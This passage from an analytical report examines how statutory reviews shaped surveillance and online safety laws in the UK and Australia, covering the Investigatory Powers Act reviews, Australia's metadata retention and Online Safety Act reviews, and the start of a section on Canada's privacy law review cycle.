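On 5 June 2023 the Home Secretary opened a separate consultation on changing the notices rules, "alongside" the two reviews, according to the statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023). The consultation closed on 31 July, and the government published its response in November. The duty on companies to give notice of changes to their services came from this consultation. The section 260 report had discussed notices, mainly their cost and how prescriptive their technical requirements should be, but did not propose such a duty. The duty was also not in Anderson's terms of reference or among his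 recommendations.

The duty applies only to operators that receive a notice from the Secretary of State under section 21 of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*. The notice lists kinds of change, and the operator must report any plans to make them. The aim is to warn the government before a company introduces something, such as a new form of encryption, that would cut off existing access to data. A government factsheet, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*, states that the duty gives ministers no power to intervene in the rollout of a change. However, another measure from the same consultation requires a company that challenges a notice to maintain the status quo while the government reviews the notice.

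The technology trade association techUK was particularly concerned about the changes to notices. In its *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing*, techUK complained that the government had not adequately addressed many of its members' objections. The consultation led ministers to drop plans to strengthen enforcement and to compel companies to take part in talks before a notice was issued. But the proposed changes to notices never went through an independent review.

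In its notes on the Act, the Home Office wrote that the measures "have been driven by" the Home Secretary's review and Anderson's recommendations. But a few pages later it wrote that the changes to notices came from the consultation, so the general statement gives the reviews too much credit.

New controls on datasets held by other organisations also originated outside the reviews of the Act, in this case in routine oversight. Part 7 covered only datasets that the agencies kept themselves, so the agencies could search a company's or another department's data on its own systems without a Part 7 warrant. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office examined this practice in 2019. It found that the agencies were complying with the law, but recommended that the government consider bringing the practice under the Office's oversight. Anderson mentioned the gap without making a recommendation,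 and the 2024 Act requires a double-lock warrant for such searches.

### How independent was Anderson's review?

The Home Office describes Anderson's review as "entirely independent" of its own, which is true of his conclusions but not of his agenda. Privacy International's *Comments Submitted to the Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) objected that the section 260 report appeared to have set the scope of his work, leaving out subjects such as the bulk collection of communications data, and his terms of reference support this.

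Privacy International also called the consultation period "unacceptably short". It ran from 9 February to 10 March, and Anderson did not publish his detailed list of topics until 17 February. The government's earlier standard was 12 weeks. The agencies and police forces, by contrast, had already contributed to the Home Office's report.

Anderson acknowledged many of these limits. He wrote that the topic list was less detailed than he had wished, that the government's position on some issues had shifted during his review, and that his consultation could not replace public and parliamentary scrutiny of a bill. Privacy International objected to the choice of questions, which is consistent with his assurance that nobody had pressed him to change his views.

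The review's questions were mostly about loosening the law. Anderson could reject a proposal or add a safeguard to it, but he had little room to consider tightening the law elsewhere. Liberty, a civil liberties group, wanted stronger duties on public bodies to disclose relevant information when they apply for warrants. Privacy International wanted Judicial Commissioners to decide for themselves whether a warrant was necessary, instead of reviewing the minister's decision. Anderson agreed with Privacy International that the oversight body needed enough resources and should assess the effect of new technologies on human rights. He wrote that the two groups' other proposals on oversight fell outside his terms of reference.

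Both groups had an interest in the outcome, having recently won a case against MI5 and the Home Secretary. On 30 January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held personal data. It found serious failings from late 2014 onwards, and found that the Home Secretary had not adequately enquired whether MI5 was following the rules. Liberty (2023) cited the ruling as proof that existing safeguards did not work, and accused the government of trying to weaken them further.

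The section 260 report, laid ten days after the ruling, did not mention it. It quoted the Investigatory Powers Commissioner on the "strong culture of compliance" that inspectors had seen. The ruling came after the period for preparing the report had ended, but Privacy International pointed out that the report also left out an earlier Commissioner's 2019 criticism of MI5's "undoubted unlawful" handling of data. This shows the danger of letting a department review its own law, because a full account would have included criticism of the department's own minister. Anderson covered the case in an annex to his report.

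Privacy International also disputed the Home Office's claim that the growth of data and cloud computing had not been foreseen when the 2016 Act was passed. It cited parliamentary inquiries from 2014 and 2015 that had discussed both. Anderson agreed that most of the technological trends had been predicted, but still found the agencies' case for the new dataset rules "compelling". He had seen classified examples that campaigners could not, which makes his judgement better informed than theirs. But the examples came from the agencies that wanted the change, and the public cannot check them.

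He reported that ministers and judges had never refused to renew a dataset warrant. He took this as a sign that longer warrants would do little harm, but a sceptic could conclude that the renewal checks were weak.

### What happens next

Section 260 required only one report, so the Home Office has now met its obligation. The official text of the section was unchanged in February 2026. The 2024 Act has no review clause of its own. It provides for an annual report on the new category of datasets and a report on them to the Intelligence and Security Committee, but neither is a review of whether the law is working.

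Putting the Act into practice required further rules. *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 codes of practice and notices regulations* was the government's consultation on revised codes of practice and on regulations for the new notices, including the duty to report changes to services. The government said it had taken account of the views companies and parliamentarians expressed during the bill's passage.

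The Home Office called more substantial reform "inevitably necessary", and Anderson thought the government would need to be planning a complete replacement for the 2016 Act before the end of the decade. He wanted engineers, activists and young people to help shape the replacement, and he wanted as much openness about the powers as security allowed. Neither the 2016 Act nor the 2024 Act requires anyone to begin that work. Under the general policy of reviewing Acts three to five years after they pass, the Home Office should send Parliament an assessment of the 2024 Act between April 2027 and April 2029, but departments have often failed to produce these assessments.

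## Australia: the review of the metadata retention law

Australia's Parliament gave the review of its metadata retention law to one of its committees instead of the responsible department. Committee members from both major parties agreed on 22 recommendations, and the government eventually accepted nearly all of them. But by late 2026, only one of the recommended changes to Acts had definitely become law.

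### The 2015 scheme

Since 2015, Australian law has required phone and internet companies to keep records about their customers' communications for two years. These records, or metadata, show details such as who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what anyone said or wrote. Companies must also encrypt the records and protect them from interference, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. The rules are in Part 5-1A of the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 (the Interception Act).

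Police and ASIO, the domestic security agency, can usually obtain the records without a warrant, because their own authorised officers can approve the requests. But the scheme was meant for only 22 law enforcement and security agencies, according to iTnews' *Gov to close long-running telco metadata loophole*.

The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS), which reviewed the law, had also helped to shape it. The committee examined the bill in early 2015 and made 39 recommendations. iTnews' *Govt to adopt all changes to data retention bill* reported that the government agreed to adopt all of them. The committee's report indicated that Labor, then in opposition, supported the main elements of the scheme.

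### A late report and a much later response

Section 187N of the Interception Act required the committee to complete its review by 13 April 2020, according to the PJCIS's *Government Response* (2023). The committee published its report on 28 October, about six and a half months late, compared with an average of three years for late reviews by ministers in Western Australia. In the PJCIS's *Mandatory data retention improvements recommended* (2020), the chair said this was the committee's seventh full inquiry of the year.

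The Coalition government never responded to the report. Its Labor successor responded on 20 February 2023, nearly 28 months after the report. The Coalition was in office for about 19 of those months and Labor for about nine. In the UK, governments usually respond to committees' post-legislative inquiries within two or three months.

The delay left some of the recommendations out of date. The committee had recommended that, within 18 months of its report, the Department of Home Affairs write national guidelines for agencies using the scheme. That deadline passed in April 2022, while the Coalition was still in office. When Labor accepted the recommendation, it promised the guidelines within 18 months, according to Cyber Daily's *Canberra responds to mandatory data retention review* (2023).

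The government took far longer to respond to a voluntary inquiry into the same Act. Its response is dated 13 March 2026, eleven years after the inquiry's last public hearing (Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *Government Response*, 2026).

### How councils obtained the records

The committee's best-known finding was about a different law, the Telecommunications Act 1997. Its Section 276 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for telecoms companies and their staff to disclose information about customers' communications. Other provisions make exceptions, including one for agencies using the Interception Act.

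Section 280 of the *Telecommunications Act 1997* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) contains a much broader exception. Paragraph (1)(a) requires a warrant for disclosures connected with the work of an enforcement agency, but paragraph (1)(b) requires only that disclosures in "any other case" be "required or authorised by or under law". A council or regulator with a general legal power to demand information could therefore use that power to get records from a phone company, even though it was not on the scheme's list of agencies.

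At least 87 other agencies had used this route, according to Herbert Smith Freehills, while iTnews' *PJCIS slams loophole used by councils, others for telco metadata access* put the number at over 100. They included local councils, state fisheries bodies, a taxi regulator and the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity. Much of the evidence came from Communications Alliance, a trade association for telecoms companies. The companies had their own reasons to object, because these bodies often asked for a lot of data and did not contribute to the cost of the scheme.

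Parliament had already limited paragraph (b) so that a party to a civil case generally can't use it to obtain records that a company keeps solely because of the retention scheme. No similar limit applied to councils.

Home Affairs denied that the paragraph was a loophole. The committee expressed "disappointment" at the department's response and at its failure to help find a way to amend the section. It also invited the bodies that gained access through the paragraph to justify that access. Few replied, and none convinced the committee.

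### What repeal would do

If Parliament repealed paragraph (b), a company could no longer hand over records merely because some other law authorised the request. It would need another exception, such as the customer's consent or a threat to someone's life.

The committee thought repeal alone would not be enough. In a speech presenting the report, the committee's chair, Hastie (2020), quoted a passage on how a wide range of agencies could also obtain telecommunications data under section 313(3) of the same Act. In Recommendation 15 (one of 22, all reproduced in the legal blog post *Metadata Retention*, 2020), the committee therefore recommended that Parliament repeal paragraph (b) and that the government introduce any further amendments needed to close every other route. Only ASIO and the criminal law enforcement agencies listed in the Interception Act could then authorise access, and only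 under that Act.

According to InnovationAus, the government promised to repeal the paragraph but replace it with one giving access to "specified entities" when this was necessary and proportionate to "an allowable purpose". Depending on which entities the new law specified, some of the bodies that the committee wanted to exclude could keep their access, so the government could keep its promise in full without carrying out the recommendation.

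### What the government accepted

Attorney-General Dreyfus (2023) announced in *Government commits to significant metadata reform* that the government had accepted all but two of the recommendations. It accepted one of the two in part and "noted" the other because that recommendation needed support from the states and territories. The noted recommendation appears to be recommendation 17, which would have applied federal rules on reporting data breaches to state and territory police.

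The recommendation the government partly accepted was probably number 14, which would have made it harder for ASIO to obtain the records. The government objected that this "would be a fundamental change to ASIO's operations", according to Information Age's *Government acts to finally reform metadata regime*.

The government accepted several of the other 20 recommendations only in principle, including the repeal of section 280(1)(b) and a requirement to store the retained records in Australia. It wanted more consultation on the storage rule, partly because of the possible cost to companies. Information Age therefore overstated the commitment when it reported that the government had accepted all 20 "fully".

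The committee had asked for a good deal of legislation. Seventeen of its 22 recommendations (77 percent) called for amendments to Acts, compared with 56 percent in the Western Australian committee reviews. Among other things, it wanted Parliament to:

- define the "content or substance" of a communication, so that companies would know what they must not disclose as metadata
- reduce the number of officers who could authorise access, which ran into the thousands
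- require agencies to delete records they no longer needed
- set a deadline for the minister's annual reports on the scheme
- allow the committee to begin another review by June 2025.

Of the other five, three were for guidelines or standards, one was the recommendation on data breaches, and one was to keep the two-year retention period.

### What Parliament enacted

Recommendation 8, on record-keeping, is the only one that certainly became law. Since 11 October 2023, amendments have required telecoms companies to keep more detailed records of the data they disclose. The new duties also cover the disclosures under section 280(1)(b) that the committee wanted to stop.

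This amendment is only partly attributable to the review. The committee had proposed it, and the government cited the bill in its response. But the bill was already before Parliament by then, and the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 41, 2022–23* traces another part of the bill, on disclosures in emergencies, to recommendations by coroners and the Australian Law Reform Commission. The government might have changed the record-keeping rules anyway while amending that part of the Act.

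For three of the other recommendations, official texts of the two Acts show that Parliament had not made the change by a particular date. The 2025 text of the Interception Act is the Federal Register of Legislation's *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979* (2025).

| Recommended change | Government's answer in 2023 | Position in the official text |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal section 280(1)(b) of the Telecommunications Act | Accepted in principle, with a replacement | Still in force on 5 March 2025 |
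| Repeal section 179 of the Interception Act, which allows access to enforce fines and protect public revenue | Accepted, at least in part | Still in the Act on 5 November 2025 |
| Add a provision requiring ASIO to consider privacy before obtaining records | Accepted, at least in part | No separate provision on 5 November 2025 |

Both Acts have changed since those dates. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Telecommunications Act 1997* (1997) lists a version from 27 October 2026, and the Federal Register of Legislation's *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979* (1979) lists one from 27 August 2026. But what is known of the later bills does not suggest that Parliament enacted the committee's main proposals:

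- The Federal Register of Legislation's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* (2025) amended both Acts, but as part of a law on overseeing the intelligence agencies.
- The official summary in the Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* (2025), now law, does not mention section 280. The Parliamentary Library's *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* describes its changes to surveillance law as "targeted and confined".
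- The Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications Amendment (Enhancing Consumer Safeguards) Bill 2025* (2025) summarises a bill on consumer protection that passed the House of Representatives in May 2026. The summary does not mention section 280 either.

Section 280(1)(b) was therefore probably still in force in late 2026, though this evidence does not settle the matter. There is even less evidence about the other 13 recommended amendments. Parliament may have enacted some of the minor ones as part of other bills, so the confirmed total of one in 17, or 6 percent, is a minimum. The same review would look very successful if it were measured by government acceptance, which was about 90 percent.

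### Waiting for a bigger reform

The government says it has waited mainly because it is preparing a much larger reform. In 2019 the Coalition commissioned Dennis Richardson to review the whole legal framework for the intelligence agencies. He recommended replacing the Interception Act, the Surveillance Devices Act and parts of the ASIO Act with a single new law. Labor said in 2023 that it was working on this law, and Home Affairs was still preparing it in 2025. Since the government plans to repeal the Interception Act, it makes some sense not to rewrite it first.

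This does not explain the delay over section 280(1)(b), because the Telecommunications Act is not one of the laws that Richardson wanted to replace. The government had assigned the repeal to a different department, the one responsible for communications. Parliament also amended the Telecommunications Act in the meantime, so it had at least one opportunity to repeal the section.

Speaking for the Coalition in the debate on the *Crimes and Other Legislation Amendment (2026 Omnibus No. 1) Bill 2026*, Leeser (2026) complained that Labor had spent nearly four years without producing the wider reform. He was right that no such bill had appeared, though the Coalition had itself left the committee's report unanswered. The government had to act because certain police powers to disrupt online crime were due to expire in September 2026, but the bill extended those powers for another three years instead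 of making the wider reform.

### The encryption law and its two reviewers

In 2018 Parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act, which lets agencies compel technology companies to help them access encrypted communications. Two bodies reviewed it. The first was the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, a statutory office holder who examines whether security laws work, remain necessary and protect individual rights. The Monitor can see relevant material at any classification level and can compel people to answer questions, according to a committee notice republished by the NSW Bar Association.

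Before the bill passed, the PJCIS had recommended that it require a review by the Monitor within 18 months. Computerworld's *Parliamentary committee seeks independent scrutiny of ‘encryption’ legislation* (2019) reported that the committee requested a review itself in March 2019, the first time it had referred a law to the Monitor. The committee asked the Monitor, James Renwick, to report by 1 March 2020 so that it could use his findings in its own statutory review.

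Section 187N originally covered that second review too. In December 2019 Parliament moved it to another Act and set a deadline of 30 September 2020, so the committee did not have to finish both reviews at once (Federal Register of Legislation, 2019). It makes sense for an expert to establish the facts before a committee of politicians decides what to recommend, since few committees have the time or technical knowledge to do both.

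There is little evidence that the review led to much legislation. According to a directory published by CodaMail, a commercial vendor, the independent review recommended 33 reforms, most of which were unimplemented in early 2026. This is weak evidence, and it does not show which reforms Parliament enacted or how the government responded to the two reviews.

A later review by the Monitor is a clearer example of a recommendation becoming law. It covered the 2021 Act that created the expiring powers against online crime. One of those powers, the network activity warrant, lets police gather intelligence on criminal groups, but the law restricted the use of that intelligence in court. The Monitor recommended that prosecutors be able to disclose material that might clear a defendant. The government included this change in the 2025 bill on surveillance law, and the Monitor told the PJCIS that the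 bill effectively implemented the recommendation.

Even in this case, it is unclear whether the Monitor's report led to the change. The government introduced the bill on 27 August 2025, five days before the report was published. Ministers may have seen the report in advance, or they may already have planned the change. The bill as introduced left out two other changes from the same recommendation, which the Monitor considered minor and uncontroversial. One of them would let people get legal advice about orders to assist the police.

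### The committee as reviewer

The PJCIS was more independent of the government than the Home Office was when it reviewed the UK's surveillance law. Parliament set the committee's task by statute, and unlike Anderson in the UK, the committee did not depend on a minister to choose its questions. It published its own report and was willing to criticise Home Affairs. It could also take evidence in private, and the contents page of its report, published by the Parliament of Australia, refers to witnesses at private hearings.

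Both major parties had backed the scheme in 2015, and the committee's members came from those parties. The committee rejected calls from civil liberties groups to require a warrant for access, and it kept the two-year retention period. Its chair said the recommendations would improve the scheme without having "a great effect" on the work of police and ASIO. Reviewers from outside those parties might have questioned the scheme itself more seriously.

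The review's greater weakness was that it could not force the government to respond. A six-month deadline, like the one in Australia's greenhouse reporting law, would have required the Coalition government to respond by about April 2021. It would not have guaranteed amendments, as Labor's response shows.

The committee had far more influence in 2015, when the government wanted to pass the bill and the committee's backing helped secure Labor's support. The government agreed to all 39 of the committee's recommendations within days. By 2020 the scheme was in force and would continue whether or not ministers responded to the report.

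## Australia: the review of the Online Safety Act

The government supported outright fewer than a third of the 67 recommendations from the review of Australia's Online Safety Act, whereas it had accepted nearly all of those from the metadata review. But about 25 months after the reviewer finished, Parliament passed a major law based on her central recommendation, a duty of care for online services.

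### The 2021 Act and its review clause

The Online Safety Act 2021 took effect on 23 January 2022 and deals mainly with individual pieces of harmful material. A regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, runs separate schemes for cyberbullying of children, abuse of adults, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal or restricted content. In the first two schemes, the person affected normally has to complain to the platform first. If the material is still there 48 hours later, the Commissioner can order the platform to remove it. The Commissioner's staff also make informal requests, which *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (Rickard, 2024) called the quickest way to get harmful material taken down.

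The Act did less to regulate how platforms run their services. The government set out "Basic Online Safety Expectations" but could not enforce them. Industry codes and standards were enforceable, but the highest fine under the Act was A$782,500, which is trivial for the largest platforms.

The review clause, section 239A, is quoted in full in the terms of reference published by the Australian Government. It required the minister to "cause to be conducted an independent review" within three years, and to table the report within 15 sitting days of receiving it. It is stronger than section 260 of the UK's surveillance law, which let the responsible department review itself. But section 239A set no deadline for a government response, and it left unclear whether the review had to start or finish within the three years. The Law Council of Australia, in *Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act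 2021* (2024), interpreted the three years as a deadline for starting.

### Three years from announcement to law

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 November 2023 | The communications minister, Michelle Rowland, announces the review, a year early |
| 31 October 2024 | The reviewer, Delia Rickard, delivers her report |
| November 2024 | Rowland promises a duty of care, and Parliament bans social media accounts for under-16s |
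| 4 February 2025 | The government tables the report |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | The government consults on the duty of care |
| 14 April 2026 | The government responds to the report |
| May 2026 | The government publishes an issues paper on the duty |
| 8 September 2026 | The government publishes a draft bill |
| October 2026 | The House of Representatives passes the bill with 23 amendments |
| 25 November 2026 | The bill completes its passage through Parliament |

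Rickard finished the review 12 weeks before the Act's third anniversary, so it was on time under any reading of the clause. According to the Australian Government's *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, Rowland had brought the review forward so that the law could keep pace with changes online.

The longest delay came after the report, when the government took more than 17 months to respond. That period included a general election in May 2025. The response was still quicker than the one to the metadata review. Parliament passed the law about seven months after the response and 11 weeks after the draft bill appeared. The public had only two weeks to comment on the draft.

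### Why Rickard wanted a duty of care

Rickard wanted to keep and strengthen the removal schemes. But she concluded that removing material, even combined with the existing codes and expectations, was not enough given the scale of the problem.

A duty of care makes a company responsible for how it designs and runs its service. Rickard compared it to workplace safety law, which makes employers responsible for risks to their staff. If an algorithm kept recommending videos about extreme dieting to a teenager, a regulator under a removal scheme would have to decide whether each video broke the rules, and new ones would keep appearing. A duty of care would let the regulator ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to find and reduce the risk from its algorithm. *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, which defends an earlier British version of the idea, also distinguishes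 regulating a service's design from ordering the removal of particular items.

Her argument was mainly about incentives. Platforms make money by keeping people online, and sensational or extreme material often does this well. She thought companies tended to improve safety late, and only under heavy public pressure. Her example was sextortion, in which criminals threaten to share intimate images of their victims. Meta announced measures against it in 2024, although the problem had been growing for about a decade.

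Rickard therefore wanted every service to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms. The largest and riskiest services would also have to assess their risks at least once a year, reduce them, measure the results and report publicly. The Commissioner would be able to write binding codes on particular harms, and the maximum fine would rise to A$50 million or 5 percent of global turnover, whichever was greater.

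### The age limit came first

The government had Rickard's report for three months before tabling it. This may not have breached the 15-day limit, because the limit counts only days when Parliament sits and the three months included the summer break. But the government made two major decisions on online safety before the public could read the report.

The first was to adopt Rickard's main idea. In mid-November 2024 Rowland announced that the government would legislate for a duty of care, which The New Daily (2024) described as a key recommendation of a report not yet released. The second was the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which Parliament passed later that month. The ban requires certain platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts (Fraser and Griffiths, *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*).

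None of Rickard's 67 recommendations was for a minimum age. Parliament added the ban to the Online Safety Act before the independent report on the Act was published, so the public debate took place without it. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025, four months before the government responded to the review.

Still, the ban may have helped the case for a duty of care. In remarks published by the Australian Government, the minister told Parliament that some members, in their speeches and proposed amendments on the age bill, had pointed to the need for one.

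### What the government agreed to

The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) states that the government will "implement, wholly or partially, or further consider" 64 of the 67 recommendations. That is 96 percent, but the response's own table gives a less impressive picture:

| Government's answer | Number | What the answer means |
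|---|---|---|
| Support | 21 | The government supports every element |
| Support in principle | 20 | It supports the aim, but may prefer another method or need to consider resources and timing |
| Note | 23 | It needs further analysis before it can take a position |
| Not supported | 3 | It rejects the recommendation |

The government's total of 64 includes 23 recommendations on which it had not taken a position. "Noting" a recommendation commits a government at most to considering it, and the response set no deadline for doing so.

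The 23 recommendations that the government noted also had very different prospects. One was to lower the threshold for removing abuse of adults. The government wrote that this would probably be "operationally burdensome and counterproductive", which is close to a rejection. Another was to give priority to the duty of care, which the government was already doing. A third was about whether to create one regulator for all online harms, and Rickard herself suggested leaving it until around the next review.

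Five more recommendations would have separated the Act from Australia's National Classification Scheme, which the Act uses to define restricted content. Rickard reported that both industry and the Commissioner considered the scheme unsuitable for this purpose, but the government wanted to finish other reforms first.

The 21 recommendations the government supported are the best measure of what it promised. Three concern education and funding, and the other 18 call for changes to the law. At least 12 of those 18 appear, in whole or in part, in the Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in September.

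Several of the 12 are small repairs to the removal schemes. The draft:

- cut the wait before the Commissioner can act on abuse or cyberbullying from 48 hours to 24
- let the Commissioner waive the initial complaint if a platform has no working complaints system, or if complaining could put the person at further risk
- removed the need for a new complaint when someone reposts material within six months of a removal notice
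- allowed the Commissioner to order app stores and search engines to remove "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images of people.

### The duty that Parliament enacted

Rickard recommended that companies have a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms. The draft bill instead required them to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". What is practicable depends on factors such as the likelihood and severity of the harm, the cost of reducing it and the effect on privacy.

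This is not as broad as Rickard's version, because the draft defined a safe environment using lists. Companies would have to protect everyone from "seriously harmful" material and conduct, including child sexual abuse, threats of violence, encouragement of suicide and support for terrorism. For children, the list also included pornography, bullying and the promotion of disordered eating. Companies would also have to protect children from harmful design features, such as endless feeds and view counts on posts. The minister could add to all these lists.

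Michael Davis (2026), a law researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, argued that the lists made the duty much narrower than the one Rickard recommended. The draft's definition of a safe environment did not protect adults from harmful design. Because the duty was framed around listed material, Davis expected companies to meet it by taking more of that material down, which would undermine the intended shift towards safer systems. He also thought the duty was unlikely to cover risks to elections or media freedom, which are central to the EU's Digital Services Act.

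The draft also required companies to identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks" in a written assessment and take effective measures to address them, and failing to do so would breach the duty. A court could read these steps as restoring much of what the lists left out, which would answer part of this criticism. Davis accepted that the obligation to manage risks could conceivably extend to any type of risk, but doubted that it would in practice.

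Davis was writing about the September draft, which the House and Senate later amended. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), has a section on different standards for children and adults in its table of contents, so the difference was still an issue shortly before the final vote.

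Other recommendations fared as follows:

| Rickard's recommendation | Response in April 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk assessments by the services with the greatest reach or risk | Supported in principle | Strengthened: the draft covered all providers, though the minister could exempt low-risk ones |
| Yearly transparency reports by the same services | Supported in principle | Weakened: the draft required reports only when the Commissioner asks for them |
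| Binding codes written by the Commissioner | Supported in principle | Weakened: the draft provided for guidelines, with binding rules on some matters such as risk assessments |
| Data access for independent researchers | Supported in principle | Kept: the draft allowed access for approved university researchers, with details left to later rules |
| A commission of three or more members to replace the single Commissioner | Supported in principle | Not adopted in the draft, which kept a single Commissioner |
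| Fines of up to 5 percent of global turnover | Supported | Kept, but only after a deal in the Senate |
| An ombuds scheme for complaints about digital platforms | Noted | Kept in some form after the same deal |
| Automatic extra duties for services used by over 10 percent of Australians | Not supported | Dropped |
| Licences for major services | Not supported | Dropped |

The government had fully "supported" the 5 percent fine in April. But in the text above its table, it promised only to raise fines to a more proportionate level, in line with the under-16s law or similar legislation. Its original proposal for the bill then set the maximum at A$109 million, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk of multibillion-dollar fines* (2026). For the largest companies, 5 percent of global revenue could be billions of dollars.

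The government had no majority in the Senate and the opposition Coalition was against the bill, so the government needed the Greens' votes. Stan (2026) reported in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that, in return for their support, the Greens obtained the 5 percent fine, an external complaints body and a right for users to sue platforms that breach the duty. Rickard had recommended the fine, and the complaints body resembles her ombuds scheme, but the right to sue was not among her 67 recommendations.

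The right to sue may be the biggest addition to her plan. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes Tina Popa, a law lecturer, as saying that the original framework aimed to prevent harm but gave individuals no dedicated way to seek compensation. Under the Act, users will be able to take a company to court themselves instead of relying entirely on the regulator.

### Where the duty of care came from

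The duty of care predates Rickard's review. In early 2018 Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, began developing a version for social media in Britain. The UK government proposed a variant in April 2019, according to Carnegie UK's *Lords Communications and Digital Committee enquiry into Digital Regulation* (2024). The EU passed its Digital Services Act in 2022, and the UK passed its own Online Safety Act in 2023. One of Rickard's four stated goals was to bring Australia into line with the best practice emerging abroad.

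Pressure also came from within Australia. The Greens said they had campaigned for such a law for years. Digital Rights Watch's *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026) welcomed the government's plan as an answer to the group's calls for a duty of care. At the end of 2024 Zoe Daniel, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill on the subject, which has since lapsed, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. A joint parliamentary committee had also recommended a duty of care, and Rowland credited both its report and Rickard's when she defended her plan.

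Rowland committed to a duty of care about two weeks after Rickard delivered the report. A government rarely settles a major policy that quickly, so ministers may already have been leaning towards one. But there is no direct evidence that they had decided on it before the review.

The strongest evidence of the review's influence is that the government used the report in its formal case for the law. Australian departments normally have to analyse the likely effects of a major proposal. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the communications department submitted Rickard's report instead of a new analysis, which shows that officials relied on her work when they prepared the bill. The Office, which oversees these analyses, accepted the report after checking that it was relevant and covered the required questions. It does not assess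 the quality of reviews used in this way, so its acceptance does not show that Rickard's case was sound.

Australia would probably have adopted some kind of duty of care eventually, given the foreign laws and the campaign at home. The review seems to have affected the timing more, because it gave Rowland an independent recommendation to cite just before Parliament debated the under-16s ban. It also shaped many of the details, though the government narrowed some of them.

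The repairs to the removal schemes are easier to attribute to the review. They follow Rickard's recommendations closely, and they concern features specific to the Australian Act, so foreign laws are an unlikely source. It is less clear whether the 5 percent fine came from the review. The figure matches Rickard's, and the government had left it out of its own proposal. But the EU and Canada also set fines as a percentage of revenue, and the Greens may have taken the idea from them.

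### Objections to the new law

The bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House by 97 to 43. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "authoritarian" and said it would allow political censorship. In *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form*, the Liberal Party objected that the draft had inadequate safeguards for free speech and journalism and gave the communications minister too much power. The draft let the minister extend the lists of harmful material, but only after seeking the Commissioner's advice.

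The US ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms and very large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. He was also defending American companies, which he said would bear a disproportionate burden. Concern about excessive removal extends beyond the law's opponents. Mallesons (2026), an Australian law firm, raised a possible chilling effect on free expression. The communications department acknowledged that services might moderate content more strictly than intended, and planned to address this through guidance.

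The department added this risk because Rickard's report had not specifically identified it. The omission points to a weakness in using a review as the official analysis of a bill, since a report that recommends a change may examine its risks less closely. The department also estimated that the reforms would cost Australian businesses about A$1.4 million a year on average. This is a very small sum, but it excludes foreign businesses, which run many of the largest platforms.

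The bill contained some protections for speech. The September draft did not require companies to act on lawful private communications between consenting adults. The version the Senate committee examined also had provisions on "excluded material", under which the committee considered public health, public interest and religious material.

Critics such as Taylor and Brat feared that the law would restrict too much speech, while Davis thought it did too little to regulate the design of platforms. Both concerns could be valid, because a duty based on lists of harmful material could encourage companies to remove too many posts and still leave the algorithms that spread them largely unchanged.

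### The promised second review

Rickard recommended another independent review within three years of the main reforms taking effect, or by 2029, whichever came first. The government marked this as "supported", which it defined as supporting every element. But it promised in writing to hold a review within three years of the new legislation commencing, without the 2029 limit.

The draft bill followed the government's version. It changed section 239A so that the three years would run from the start of the duty of care, which was to take effect 12 months after royal assent. With the duty starting in late 2027, the review would be due by about late 2030, at least a year later than Rickard wanted.

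Parliament probably passed this change to section 239A. News reports of the amendments do not mention it, but they do not list every change. Without it, the Act would probably not require a second review, because section 239A originally required only one, which Rickard has completed.

The draft wording would also keep the clause's main gap, which is that the government has no deadline for responding to the review. The minister would again have to commission an independent review and table the report.

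Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. In that case, Parliament could abolish the duty of care two years before anyone has to review it.

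## Canada and Japan: privacy laws reviewed on a repeating cycle

Canada's private-sector privacy law requires a review every five years, and Japan's requires one about every three, whereas the UK's Investigatory Powers Act and Australia's Online Safety Act each required only one. Japan has amended its law after both of its reviews so far, most recently in July 2026. Canada's Parliament has produced two reports in 25 years. Part of the first became law after eight years, and the main proposal in the second was still in an unpassed bill in late 2026.

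### Canada's five-year clause

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) governs how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information. The Privacy Commissioner investigates complaints under it but has to ask the Federal Court for a binding order.

Part 1 of the Act, which contains the privacy rules, came into force on 1 January 2001. Section 29, as reproduced in Proteus-Cyber's *Review of Part by parliamentary committee*, requires a parliamentary committee to review Part 1 every five years after that date. The committee has a year to report, or longer if the House of Commons allows, and must list any changes it recommends. When the first review opened, the committee's chair said the section called for "a broad-ranging examination of part 1", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But section 29 does not require the government to respond,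 and it provides no remedy if a committee never starts a review.

| Review due | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2006 | A House of Commons committee began the review that year and reported in May 2007, with 25 recommendations |
| 2011 | No review |
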